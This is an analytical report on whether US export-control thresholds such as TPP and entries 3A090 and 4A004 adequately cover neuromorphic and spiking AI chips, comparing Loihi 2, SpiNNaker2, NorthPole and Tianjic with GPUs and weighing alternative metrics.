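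The amount of arithmetic is a second obstacle to training a model from scratch. Training Qwen2.5-7B took roughly 3.8 × 10²³ MACs, assuming three MACs per weight per token for 7 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens. Hala Point would need more than 30 years to do this at its highest SynOp rate. If only 10% of inputs were active and the chip skipped the silent ones, training would take about 13 years, provided the network learned equally well with so little activity.

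A rule that limits training by restricting chips with a high TPP is therefore almost as effective if it leaves out today's spiking chips. SpikingBrain does show a way around US controls on NVIDIA's GPUs, but it relies on Chinese GPUs with a similar TPP rather than on spiking chips.

A more serious limitation of such a rule is that developers can convert existing models into spiking ones. Conversion takes a small fraction of the original training, and the spike-driven Qwen2.5-14B needed no further training. Pan and colleagues estimate that 32 A100s can complete the language version of SpikingBrain2.0 within a week. Once a developer has published a capable model, limits on training hardware do little to stop others from adapting it to spiking chips, and what those chips can then do depends on how well they run the model.

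## Could many low-scoring chips add up to a frontier system?

Low-scoring spiking chips could in principle add up to a frontier system, but it would take thousands of today's chips to do the job of a few GPUs. A model with 70 billion parameters would fill about 5,600 Loihi 2 chips but fits on a single H200. At the sparsity researchers have achieved so far, a future spiking chip with a TPP of 1,600 could do the work of a dense chip that scores 4,200 to 8,000, so two to four such spiking chips would match an H200's arithmetic performance. Keeping the weights on the chips would take far more of them, though, and GPUs can exploit some of the same sparsity.

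### How many Loihi 2 chips would hold a large model?

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so these estimates assume round figures of 70 billion parameters for a large model and one trillion for a frontier model.

The only measured starting point is the 370-million-parameter model in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Each of its 24 chips held one block of 12.6 million weights. The seven extra chips for the output layer would hold fewer than 5 million each, so some layers store far fewer weights per chip than others.

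| Weights per chip | Basis | Chips for 70 billion | Chips for 1 trillion | Largest model on Hala Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 million | One block per chip, as tested | 5,600 | 79,000 | 14.5 billion |
| 15.7 million | All connection memory in 120 cores, 8-bit weights | 4,500 | 64,000 | 18 billion |
| 50 million | Packing as tested, but 2-bit weights | 1,400 | 20,000 | 58 billion |
| 111 million | Intel's figure of 128 billion synapses for Hala Point | 630 | 9,000 | 128 billion |

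Weight precision affects the result most. Two bits are enough for weights of −1, 0 and +1, but the tested model stored each weight in 8 bits. The last row is realistic only if many connections share weights. All four rows also assume that someone could train a model of this size in a form that suits Loihi 2. The largest MatMul-free model so far has 2.7 billion parameters.

At 8 bits per weight, 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, about half of an H200's memory, and a trillion would fit on eight H200s. Based on Hala Point's maximum power, 5,600 Loihi 2 chips would draw up to 12.6 kW and 79,000 would draw up to 179 kW, compared with 0.7 kW for one H200 and 5.6 kW for eight. The chips' combined score would not be low either. At a TPP of 5.3 each, 5,600 chips have as much peak arithmetic performance as 1.9 H200s, and 79,000 have as much as 27.

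### SpiNNaker2 and external memory

SpiNNaker2 avoids this limit because it can keep weights in DRAM. Blocks and Files (2025) reports 96 gigabytes for each board of 48 chips, or 2 gigabytes per chip. At 8 bits per weight, 35 chips could store a 70-billion-parameter model and 500 could store a trillion parameters.

Much larger machines already exist, including the one in Dresden with about 35,000 chips. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Sparxity, formerly SpiNNcloud, installed another with 656,640 cores at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in November 2026. At 152 cores per chip, that is 4,320 chips. If the machine uses the usual boards, its DRAM could store more than 8 trillion 8-bit weights.

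Reading those weights would be slow. Each chip's DRAM interfaces carry 6.4 gigabytes per second, so reading 2 gigabytes takes about 0.3 seconds. Even if all 35 chips worked on every layer together, they could generate only about three tokens per second for one user. Matching the memory bandwidth of one H200 would take 750 chips, which together would have more than twice the H200's TPP.

The Jülich chips also have about 86 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total, so 70 billion 8-bit weights might just fit without using DRAM. But the machine's multiplier arrays have a combined TPP of about 200,000, equal to 13 H200s, so a large model running on it would not be running on a low-scoring system.

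### Links between chips and one token at a time

Chips exchange data far more slowly than they read their own memory. Intel reports that Hala Point has 16,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth but only 5 terabytes per second between chips, or about 4.3 gigabytes per second per chip.

In the 24-chip test, this mattered little. Abreu and colleagues found that adding chips slowed each step only up to about five chips, because each chip sends just one list of 1,024 numbers to the next. A larger model would not divide so neatly, because the number of weights in a block grows with the square of its width. A block 8,192 numbers wide has 64 times as many weights as one 1,024 wide and needs 64 chips, and a 70-billion-parameter model would have 87 such blocks.

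The 64 chips would have to share inputs and combine partial sums. Each chip would hold twelve tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 weights. If every tile takes in 1,024 numbers and sends out 1,024 partial sums, at 32 bits each, a chip exchanges about 98 kilobytes per token. Its share of the link bandwidth would allow roughly 44,000 tokens per second, well above the 6,632 that the smaller model reached. Messages that pass through several chips would use up much of that margin, but the links could probably carry the traffic.

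Delay is a bigger problem than bandwidth when the model generates text. The test system needed 24 milliseconds to pass one token through 24 blocks, or about a millisecond per block. At that pace, 87 blocks would take 87 milliseconds, or about 11 tokens per second for one user. An H200 can read the weights of the same model up to 69 times per second. Dividing each block among 64 chips would probably slow the spiking system further, because the model repeatedly needs a total over a whole layer, which would have to be combined from many chips.

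During generation for one user, only 64 of the roughly 5,600 chips would be working at any moment. Keeping all of them busy would require generating at least 87 texts at once. That is feasible with a MatMul-free model, which needs little memory per text. But if a transformer has 80 layers and stores 2,048 16-bit numbers for each token in each layer, a text of 8,000 tokens takes up 2.6 gigabytes, as much as the connection memory of 167 Loihi 2 chips. Serving 87 such texts would require another 14,500 chips.

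### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models make the memory problem worse. SpikingBrain-76B would need about 6,000 Loihi 2 chips to hold all 76 billion of its parameters, although the 12 billion active for each token would fill only 950. The idle chips would draw less power, but the builder would still have to buy them.

A GPU keeps the unused experts in DRAM, which takes up much less silicon per weight. For one user, it also runs faster because it reads only the active weights. At 8 bits per weight, an H200's maximum speed rises from 63 tokens per second for a dense 76-billion-parameter model to 400 for one that reads 12 billion parameters per token. With many users, different tokens need different experts and the GPU must read more of them, so the gain per token shrinks.

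### A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 1,600

Loihi 2 is a small research chip, and a company could build a much larger spiking processor on a modern manufacturing process. TPP would understate its useful work by a factor that depends on the effective MAC density, r:

understatement factor = 1 / r

If a network needs only a quarter of its dense MACs, r is 0.25 and the factor is 4. This factor is an upper limit that ignores overheads.

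*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* reports the following values for its sparse language models. The lower number in each pair includes the output layer, which stays fairly dense, and the higher number excludes it.

| Model | Understatement factor | Adjusted score of a chip with a TPP of 1,600 | Chips that match one H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, weaker penalty | 2.6–2.7 | 4,200–4,300 | 3.6–3.8 |
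| 370 million, weaker penalty | 2.8–3.3 | 4,500–5,200 | 3.0–3.5 |
| 370 million, stronger penalty | 4.2–5.0 | 6,700–8,000 | 2.0–2.4 |

The factor of 5 comes from the smallest model, with the greatest loss of accuracy and without a layer that any complete system needs. For the largest model, the factor is 2.6.

Sparsity also explains only part of why several such chips could replace an H200. Ten ordinary dense chips, each with a TPP of 1,600, would have the same peak arithmetic as one H200, and skipping zeros reduces the number of chips needed to between two and four. A single chip would match the H200 only at an effective MAC density of 10%.

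A chip could raise the factor by also skipping zero weights, which make up about 35% of the weights in the 370-million-parameter model. If the 2.7-billion-parameter model had the same share, and the chip skipped these zeros without overhead, the factor would rise to between 4 and 8. The adjusted score would then be 6,400 to 12,500, still below the H200's. But Abreu and colleagues calculate that storing a 1,024 × 1,024 ternary matrix in Loihi 2's sparse format takes about 7.5 times as much memory as storing it in the dense format. They kept the dense format, in which skipping zero weights saves energy but no memory.

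### Which assumption matters most?

If the factor is 3 and both chips use the same share of their peak rate, matching one H200 takes 3.3 chips. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chips needed to replace one H200 |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.3 |
| Factor of 5 instead of 3 | 2.0 |
| Factor of 2.6 instead of 3 | 3.8 |
| The GPU also gains 20% from sparsity | 4.0 |
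| The spiking chip uses 26% of its peak and the GPU 40% | 5.1 |
| The spiking chip uses 26% of its peak and the GPU 3.2% | 0.4 |
| The spiking chips must hold 70 billion 8-bit weights on their dies | 84 |

The shares of 26% and 3.2% come from the earlier comparison of Loihi 2 with an almost idle H100. For a GPU that runs a large model for many users, 40% is a more reasonable assumption.

Memory has the largest effect on the number of chips needed. An H200 processor has about 80 billion transistors. If a spiking chip had the same number and used half of them for SRAM, at six transistors per bit, it could hold 0.83 gigabytes. At 8 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 84 such chips, and a trillion-parameter model would need 1,200. Storing weights in 4 bits would halve the number of chips, but sparse activations would not reduce it, because the chips have to store every weight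 that any input might need.

Those 84 chips would be a powerful system, with a combined TPP of 134,400, equal to 8.5 H200s. With a factor of 3, they could do the work of about 25 H200s. Many users could share that capacity, and each chip would still have a TPP of only 1,600. This is the most serious way low-scoring chips could add up. A company would have to design and manufacture a chip far larger than Loihi 2, make it work at scale, and use more than three large dies for every H200 it replaced.

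Adding DRAM could reduce the number of chips, but memory bandwidth would then limit generation speed for a single user, as it does on a GPU.

### How far could sparsity rise?

Some recent results look far better than those in the table. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with more than 99% zeros in their feed-forward layers, the large layers that process each token separately. Their 2-billion-parameter model activated an average of only 24 neurons per layer for each token and averaged 48.8% on a set of tests, compared with 49.1% for the dense version.

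A figure of 99% does not mean a hundredfold saving. A modern feed-forward layer has three weight matrices of equal size. The chip must compute the first, called the gate, in full to find out which neurons are active, and only then can it skip parts of the other two. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, give the resulting reduction in operations as

3 / (3 − 2s)

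where s is the share of zeros. At 90% zeros the reduction is 2.5-fold, and it can never exceed threefold. Cetin and colleagues put feed-forward layers at over 80% of the computation in larger models. If the other 20% stays dense, the understatement factor for the whole model is about 1.9 with 90% zeros and 2.1 with 99%.

Lomeli and colleagues raise the limit by building the gate from smaller matrices. In a model with 810 million parameters, this cut feed-forward operations by a factor of 5.8 and raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.9%. Under the same 80% assumption, operations across the whole model would fall by a factor of 3. Even these methods stay within the range of 2.6 to 5, and going beyond it would require more zeros in the rest of the model too.

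Making the whole model sparse has had a higher price. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, trained models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters that keep only the largest activations at the input of every weight matrix. They fitted the loss L of a model with N parameters and a share S of zeros to

L = E + A(S) / N^α, where A(S) = B + C × exp(β / (1 − S))

The fitted values are E = 1.86, B = 0.01, C = 1.89, α = 0.10 and β = 0.05. From these rounded constants, one can estimate how much larger a sparse model must be to match the loss of a dense one:

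| Share of zeros | Parameters, compared with the dense model | MACs, compared with the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |
| 80% | 7 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 88 times | 9 times |

By this estimate, sparsity saves about a fifth of the arithmetic at 50% zeros, but at 80% the larger sparse model needs more arithmetic than the dense one. Wang and colleagues put the best share of zeros at 46%, or 61% with ternary weights. The larger model also needs more memory, which is what spiking chips lack most. The exact multiples are uncertain because they are very sensitive to α, and newer training methods probably do better. But the formula shows why an understatement factor is misleading unless the sparse and dense models are equally good.

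Researchers disagree about whether larger models can be sparser. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) finds that the potential for sparsity grows with model size, whereas *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024) finds that sparsity hardly depends on model size. In the Q-Sparse formula, the gap in loss between sparse and dense models shrinks slowly as they grow, and a model 100 times as large still has 63% of the gap. None of these papers tests a trillion-parameter model, so a large improvement at the frontier is possible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

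### What GPUs gain from the same methods

An H200 can also do more than a dense count suggests. When it generates text for one user, it can save time by not reading weights that would be multiplied by a zero activation. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) set the smallest activations of existing models to zero without retraining. GPUs then generated text up to 1.53 times as fast with 40% of activations at zero, and up to 1.8 times as fast with 50%.

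The damage varied between models. At 50% zeros, perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.50 for Llama 2 70B and from 2.93 to 4.30 for the newer Llama 3 70B. At 65%, Llama 3 70B's perplexity reached 6.29.

The gains are larger with training. At 90% zeros, Lomeli and colleagues ran the feed-forward layers of a 5.8-billion-parameter model on a GPU 2.1 times as fast with an ordinary gate and 3.3 times as fast with their smaller gate.

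However, these speedups are for one text at a time. When a GPU processes several texts together, it must load every weight that any of them needs. If 10% of neurons are active for each text and the patterns are unrelated, the GPU must load 19% of the weights for two texts, 57% for eight and 97% for 32. So GPUs lose most of this advantage in the large batches that make them efficient. An event-driven chip with its weights on the die keeps the advantage because it can process each text separately without loading weights from off-chip memory.

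In batched tests by Cetin and colleagues, H100s processed text only 20.5% faster and used 17% less energy per token, even though over 99% of the values in the feed-forward layers were zero. Zero weights are also hard for GPUs to exploit. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that when about half the weights were zeros in scattered positions, no existing GPU program for sparse matrices ran faster than the dense one. Their own method runs whole models up to 1.41 times as fast as an earlier sparse system.

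Developers can avoid part of the problem by arranging the zeros in patterns that GPUs support. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) introduces an activation function that does this during training. Wang and colleagues found that a model with exactly 16 zeros in every 32 activations learned about as well as one with the same number of zeros in arbitrary places.

GPUs also benefit from shorter number formats, which make an H200 faster without changing its TPP, and from expert routing, which skips whole groups of neurons and so suits a GPU better than scattered zeros. Lomeli and colleagues combined expert routing with scattered zeros in a model with eight experts, two of them active. They reached 89% zeros within the experts, and the loss rose by about 4%, compared with only 0.7% for a similar share of zeros in their dense model.

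If GPUs gain about 20% from sparsity in large batches, the spiking chip's advantage falls from 2.6–5 times to 2.2–4.2 times. For a single user, a 1.8-fold GPU gain would reduce it to 1.4–2.8 times.

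## Does a low score leave a spiking chip uncontrolled?

A spiking chip with a low score faces almost no US export controls, because it falls below the limits in entry 3A090 and the one remaining entry for brain-like computers seems narrow. Today's low-scoring chips also do little computation, so the gap is smaller than some critics suggest. Their main example of a powerful chip that escapes compute thresholds is IBM's NorthPole, which does not use spikes and scores about 1,600.

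### The argument that thresholds miss neuromorphic chips

Governments often use the amount of computation as a proxy for what an AI system can do. Kashif and colleagues give three examples: the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", a 2023 US executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and export limits on chips. They argue that the proxy fails for neuromorphic chips, which complete tasks with very few of the operations counted under these rules. They call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to these chips and warn that export controls "may entirely miss" them.

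The argument combines two different quantities. The EU limit and the one in the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 are totals for a whole training run, while export limits are rates for a single chip. Training totals still work for existing large spiking models because their developers trained them on GPUs, where the operations are as easy to count as for any other model.

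The export formula also applies to spiking chips, since entry 3A090 covers any chip with a digital processing unit. To support their warning, Kashif and colleagues therefore need an example of a chip that does much more useful work than its score indicates. Other researchers have not settled the question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews ways to enforce AI rules through chips, cites the warning but does not systematically assess neuromorphic hardware.

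### NorthPole's score

Kashif and colleagues rely mainly on NorthPole, which they treat as an event-driven chip with no direct equivalent of a conventional performance rating. But according to IBM's *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024), each of the chip's 256 cores contains a vector-matrix multiplication unit, a 16-bit floating-point unit and an activation-function unit. NorthPole is an array of low-precision MAC units without spiking neurons. The confusion may come from TrueNorth, an earlier IBM chip that did use spikes. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes NorthPole as an extension of it.

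IBM's own rating confirms the score of about 1,600 given earlier. DeBole and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, rate a system of 288 NorthPole cards at 115 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so

- 115,000 trillion operations / 288 = 399 trillion operations per second per card
- TPP = 399 × 4 = 1,597

A core performs 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers, 4,096 on 4-bit numbers and 8,192 on 2-bit numbers, so all three formats give the same score. The rating implies a clock speed of about 381 MHz. IBM has also run the chip at 400 MHz, which would give a TPP of 1,678. The floating-point units could add about 400 to the TPP if each of a core's 128 lanes can do one MAC per cycle.

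NorthPole stays outside 3A090 on any of these figures, with a TPP below 2,400 and a density between 2.0 and 2.6. A large part of the reason is memory, which accounts for about half of the chip's 22 billion transistors. Akopyan (2024), of IBM, gives the amount of on-chip memory as 224 megabytes. A version that ran 20 to 50% faster would reach a TPP of 2,400, and paragraph b would then cover it if IBM sold it for data centres. With 4-bit numbers, the existing chip's operations per second are already about 50 times the threshold in entry 3A991.p.

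The full NorthPole system has a combined TPP of about 460,000, equal to that of 29 H200s, and can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model at once. NorthPole is therefore a poor example of hardware that a MAC-based score cannot measure.

### The comparison with an H100

Kashif and colleagues report that NorthPole is about 73 times as energy-efficient as an H100 and responds 2.5 times as fast. The figures come from tests by Appuswamy and colleagues on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The NorthPole system had 16 cards and processed 28 texts at once, while the single H100 processed one. The same tests include GPUs with more to do:

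| Hardware | Texts at once | Tokens per second per card | Time per token (ms) | Energy per token (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| One H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 0.21 |
| One L4 (a low-power GPU) | 64 | 1,381 | 46.3 | 0.052 |
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 0.024 |

With 16 texts, NorthPole's energy advantage over the H100 falls from 73-fold to 9-fold. Its advantage over the L4 is only 2.2-fold, although it produces each user's next token 47 times as fast. The GPU energy figures are rough because Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure how power changed with the number of texts. They used one power figure per GPU throughout, 700 W for the H100, which probably draws less with a single text.

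The systems also used different activation formats. NorthPole used 4-bit activations and the GPUs used 16-bit ones, because the team knew of no GPU software for 4-bit activations. Both stored weights in 4 bits. The model was about as accurate on NorthPole as in its original 16-bit form on a GPU, solving about 29% of a set of programming problems compared with 30%, with ten attempts at each problem.

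Comparing the systems by TPP explains most of the remaining gap. The 16 NorthPole cards have a combined TPP of about 25,600, or 1.6 times the H100's, and produced 8.5 times as many tokens as the H100 did with 16 texts, which is 5.2 times as many per unit of TPP. A factor of 4 comes from the number formats, since TPP weights a 16-bit operation four times as heavily as a 4-bit one. The other factor of 1.3 comes from NorthPole's arithmetic units being busier. If each generated token takes about 6 billion MACs, including those for one token of the prompt, NorthPole used roughly 5% of its peak rate, while the H100 used 4% with 16 texts and 0.5% with one.

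Kashif and colleagues also estimate, from "synaptic events", that NorthPole needs about 100 times fewer operations than the H100. But both systems ran the same model, which requires the same number of MACs per token on either. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's results mainly to its on-chip memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second, and secondarily to its lower precision. TPP's omission of memory bandwidth is a real limitation, but it applies to any chip with enough on-chip memory, spiking or not.

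Kashif and colleagues also argue that a chip which keeps changing its own weights is hard to inspect or certify. They cite the NorthPole paper for the claim that neuromorphic systems learn continuously, but the paper doesn't support this, because IBM trained the model beforehand and the weights stay fixed in NorthPole's memory while it runs. The concern is more relevant to chips such as the first Loihi, which has a built-in learning rule, but it would apply whatever the chip's score.

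### Entries that describe a kind of chip

A government can also control a technology by describing it, without setting a minimum speed. The US list used to do this for neural-network integrated circuits in paragraph 3A001.a.9. In the eCFR's August 2026 version, that paragraph is empty and marked "Reserved". Restoring it would cause problems, because most new smartphone processors include circuits for neural networks, and without a minimum speed the old wording could cover them all.

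Entry 4A004 still covers "neural computers" and parts specially designed for them. The first part of the definition, devices that "mimic the behavior of a neuron or a collection of neurons", describes every spiking chip. The second part distinguishes these devices by their "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on earlier data.

The second half of the definition seems to require a chip that learns in hardware, so a chip that only runs networks that are already trained would not qualify. Loihi comes close because its learning rule can change weights. Its maker could argue that changing a weight does not change the number of connections, but an official could reply that setting a weight to zero removes a connection. SpiNNaker2 can learn in software on its Arm cores, but so can any ordinary computer.

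Exporters of a chip that qualifies need a licence on national-security grounds for China and a number of other countries, even if the chip's TPP is low. A second, stricter set of controls applies only if the computer contains a chip that reaches the limits in 3A090.

One published classification suggests that BIS reads the entry narrowly. BrainChip, which sells a spiking processor called Akida, announced that BIS had classified the chip and its development software as EAR99, the residual category for items that US rules cover but no list entry describes. Exporters can generally ship these items without a licence. BrainChip said it could now sell to unrestricted customers in China, among other countries, and its then chief executive, Louis DiNardo, presented the designation as an advantage over competitors without it.

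Akida has several learning modes, so a broad reading of "neural computer" would probably have covered it. BIS may have decided that Akida does not change connections in the required way, or that a chip for small devices is not a computer. A ruling on one product does not determine the status of others. The ruling also predates entry 3A991.p, since DiNardo left BrainChip in 2021 and BIS added that entry in 2022. A similar chip that performs 8 trillion operations per second would now fall under 3A991.p.

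Kashif and colleagues recommend that rules account for a chip's architecture, for example by separating hardware with fixed weights from hardware that learns continuously or computes with analog signals. Entry 4A004 shows how hard such categories are to apply. The categories may help an auditor decide how to inspect a system, but they do not distinguish a sensor that adapts to its user from a machine that could run a large language model.

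### Machines made of low-scoring chips

The list also has entries for complete computers, but they cover few machines that combine thousands of low-scoring chips. Entry 4A090 covers a computer if any chip in it reaches the limits in 3A090. The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden has a combined TPP of about 1.6 million, but each chip's TPP is only about 50, so the entry would not cover it.

Entry 4A003 rates the whole computer, with a limit of 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS. This older measure counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which matter for scientific simulations. Loihi 2's neuron cores have no floating-point arithmetic, and SpiNNaker2's cores use 32-bit floating point, so these cores add almost nothing to the total.

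BIS could instead add up the TPP of all the chips in a machine. Hala Point would then score 6,080 if each SynOp counted as a MAC, which is above the main limit for a single chip. But a laptop processor that performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 400, so a shipment of twelve laptops would reach the same limit. Such a rule would have to apply only to chips linked to work as one machine, and would need a much higher limit.

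### Chips designed in China

A US export score has little effect on a chip that a Chinese laboratory designs and a Chinese factory makes, because there is no American seller who would need a licence. US rules can reach foreign-made chips if they contain enough American content or were made with certain American technology or equipment. Even then, a chip needs a licence under 3A090 only if it exceeds the limits, and Tianjic's TPP of 12 is well below them.

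The manufacturing process also affects whether a chip is controlled. BIS tightened its rules for foundries and packaging companies in January 2025, but only logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or a more advanced one are presumed to belong in 3A090. Tianjic is a 28-nanometre planar chip and Darwin3 is a 22-nanometre chip, so neither is covered by this presumption. Chinese foundries can make 28-nanometre chips, so a Chinese designer who loses access to foreign factories could still have a chip like Tianjic made in China.

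Controls on chipmaking machines affect Chinese designers more directly. According to the October 2023 rule, the first controls, a year earlier, covered certain manufacturing equipment as well as chips. These limits mainly target advanced processes, so they make large, fast chips harder to produce but leave small spiking chips largely unaffected.

Older processes limit how much arithmetic a given area of silicon can perform. Matching the peak arithmetic of one H200 would take about 1,320 Tianjic chips with a combined area of 19,000 mm², more than 20 times that of the H200's processor die. A Chinese developer also has little reason to build such a system, because domestic GPUs such as the MetaX C550 already have a TPP of roughly 4,500.

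China may soon restrict exports of its own chip technology. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The chip items in press accounts concern packaging and memory, not brain-inspired chips. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technologies for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, in which several pieces of silicon are placed side by side on a shared base or stacked. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026) also mentions memory chips.

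The draft could still affect a future spiking chip with stacked memory, if officials regard it as an AI chip. Large spiking systems most lack memory close to the arithmetic, and stacking would provide more of it. But the draft restricts technology that leaves China, so it would not slow development inside the country.

### Energy per inference

Kashif and colleagues propose measuring energy instead of counting operations. Regulators would require makers of chips for small devices to publish how many joules each output takes on a standard benchmark. For example, they give about 0.0025 millijoules for recognizing a handwritten digit on Loihi 2 and 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs. The paper they cite for this, by Renner and colleagues, used the first Loihi.

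Such a figure would identify efficient chips that TPP misses, including those that save energy by skipping zeros. But as a licensing threshold, it would cover the wrong products. A hearing-aid chip can use very little energy per output and still be unable to run a large model. In the NorthPole tests, a limit of 0.1 joules per token would have covered the L4 but not the H100, which has about eight times the L4's peak rate.

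Energy per token is also difficult to measure. The H100's figure fell by a factor of eight when it processed 16 texts instead of one, so a regulator would have to specify the number of texts as well as the model and its accuracy. The test also needs a finished chip and a power meter, whereas an engineer can calculate TPP from a design. Energy figures are more useful for estimating what a data centre with a known power supply could do, because a chip that uses a tenth of the energy per token can process ten times as many tokens on the same supply.

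Kashif and colleagues also suggest a "weight-change ratio", the share of a chip's connections whose weights have changed over a given period. If 1,000 of a million weights have changed, the ratio is 0.001. A sudden rise could alert an auditor that a model has adapted or that someone has tampered with it. This would help with chips that learn after certification, but it doesn't measure how powerful a chip is, since a tiny chip and a powerful one could have the same ratio.

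### Benchmark throughput

Multiplying a chip's outputs per joule by its power in watts gives its outputs per second. A regulator could set a limit on this number, for example in tokens per second on a standard language task. The limit would cover a spiking chip with high useful output, whether its speed came from sparsity, spike timing or fast memory.

The result would depend heavily on how many texts the chip processes at once. With one text, the H100 produced 406 tokens per second, less than a quarter of what each NorthPole card contributed to its system. With 16 texts, it produced almost twice as many as a NorthPole card. Chips with fast on-chip memory would therefore do better in a test with one text, which could wrongly lead to controls on a device that serves a single user well but has little total capacity.

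A small model would have a similar effect, because it might fit on a chip that could not hold a large one. Large models often need many chips. A model with 3 billion parameters needed 16 NorthPole cards, and one with 370 million needed 24 Loihi 2 chips. The regulator would therefore have to test a whole system and divide the result by its number of chips, which gives 276 prompt tokens per second for each Loihi 2 chip.

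The regulator would also have to decide who chooses the network. If every chip had to run the same dense transformer, a spiking chip would score low and might fall outside the controls. Letting makers choose any network that reaches a required accuracy would let the chip's score reflect the benefit of sparsity. The accuracy requirement would matter because the language model on Loihi 2 was much less accurate than a conventional one of similar size.

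Makers would have a reason to submit slow software and release a faster version after the sale. Independent testing, which the January 2026 rule already requires for some sales to China, would help. But the laboratory would need experts who could program unfamiliar hardware, and a foundry could not use the test to decide whether to make a new design.

### A stated conversion for synaptic operations

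BIS could make a smaller change by adding a note to 3A090 that counts each SynOp as one MAC. The count would use the highest rate the chip can reach with every input active, and the bit length would be that of the weight or the message, whichever is longer. An engineer could calculate the score from the clock speed and the number of connections the chip can update per cycle. For an analog array, the engineer would instead multiply the number of stored weights by how often the chip can read the whole array.

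The note would cover a large chip that only adds, even if its maker argues that it performs no MACs. It would also stop exporters from choosing between a SynOp rate and a dense-equivalent rate, a choice that currently puts Loihi 2's score anywhere from about 5 to 139. Its main error would be to score chips that need many timesteps too high. In the earlier example with 20 timesteps, the chip would score twice as high as its useful work justifies.

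That error would hardly matter at present, because no chip discussed here would newly fall under 3A090. With 8-bit weights, a chip would need 300 trillion SynOps per second to reach a TPP of 4,800, about 900 times Loihi 2's rate.

The conversion would still ignore the benefit of skipping zeros. BIS could correct for this by multiplying the scores of event-driven chips by five, the largest understatement in the estimates for sparse language models. A chip with an ordinary TPP of 960 would then reach the main limit of 4,800, and one with 320 would reach the lowest limit of 1,600. SpiNNaker2's score would rise from about 50 to 250. But the multiplier would be wrong for chips that run dense networks, and officials would have to decide which chips qualify, since some conventional accelerators also skip zeros. If a laptop processor that skips zeros qualified, its score would rise from 400 to 2,000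 even though it was no faster.

A throughput test could replace the fixed multiplier. BIS could use the simple conversion for all chips and require a test only for event-driven data-centre chips with a converted score of at least 320. Makers of research chips and small devices would avoid the expense of testing, while the maker of a large spiking processor would have to show how much work the chip can do before exporting it freely.
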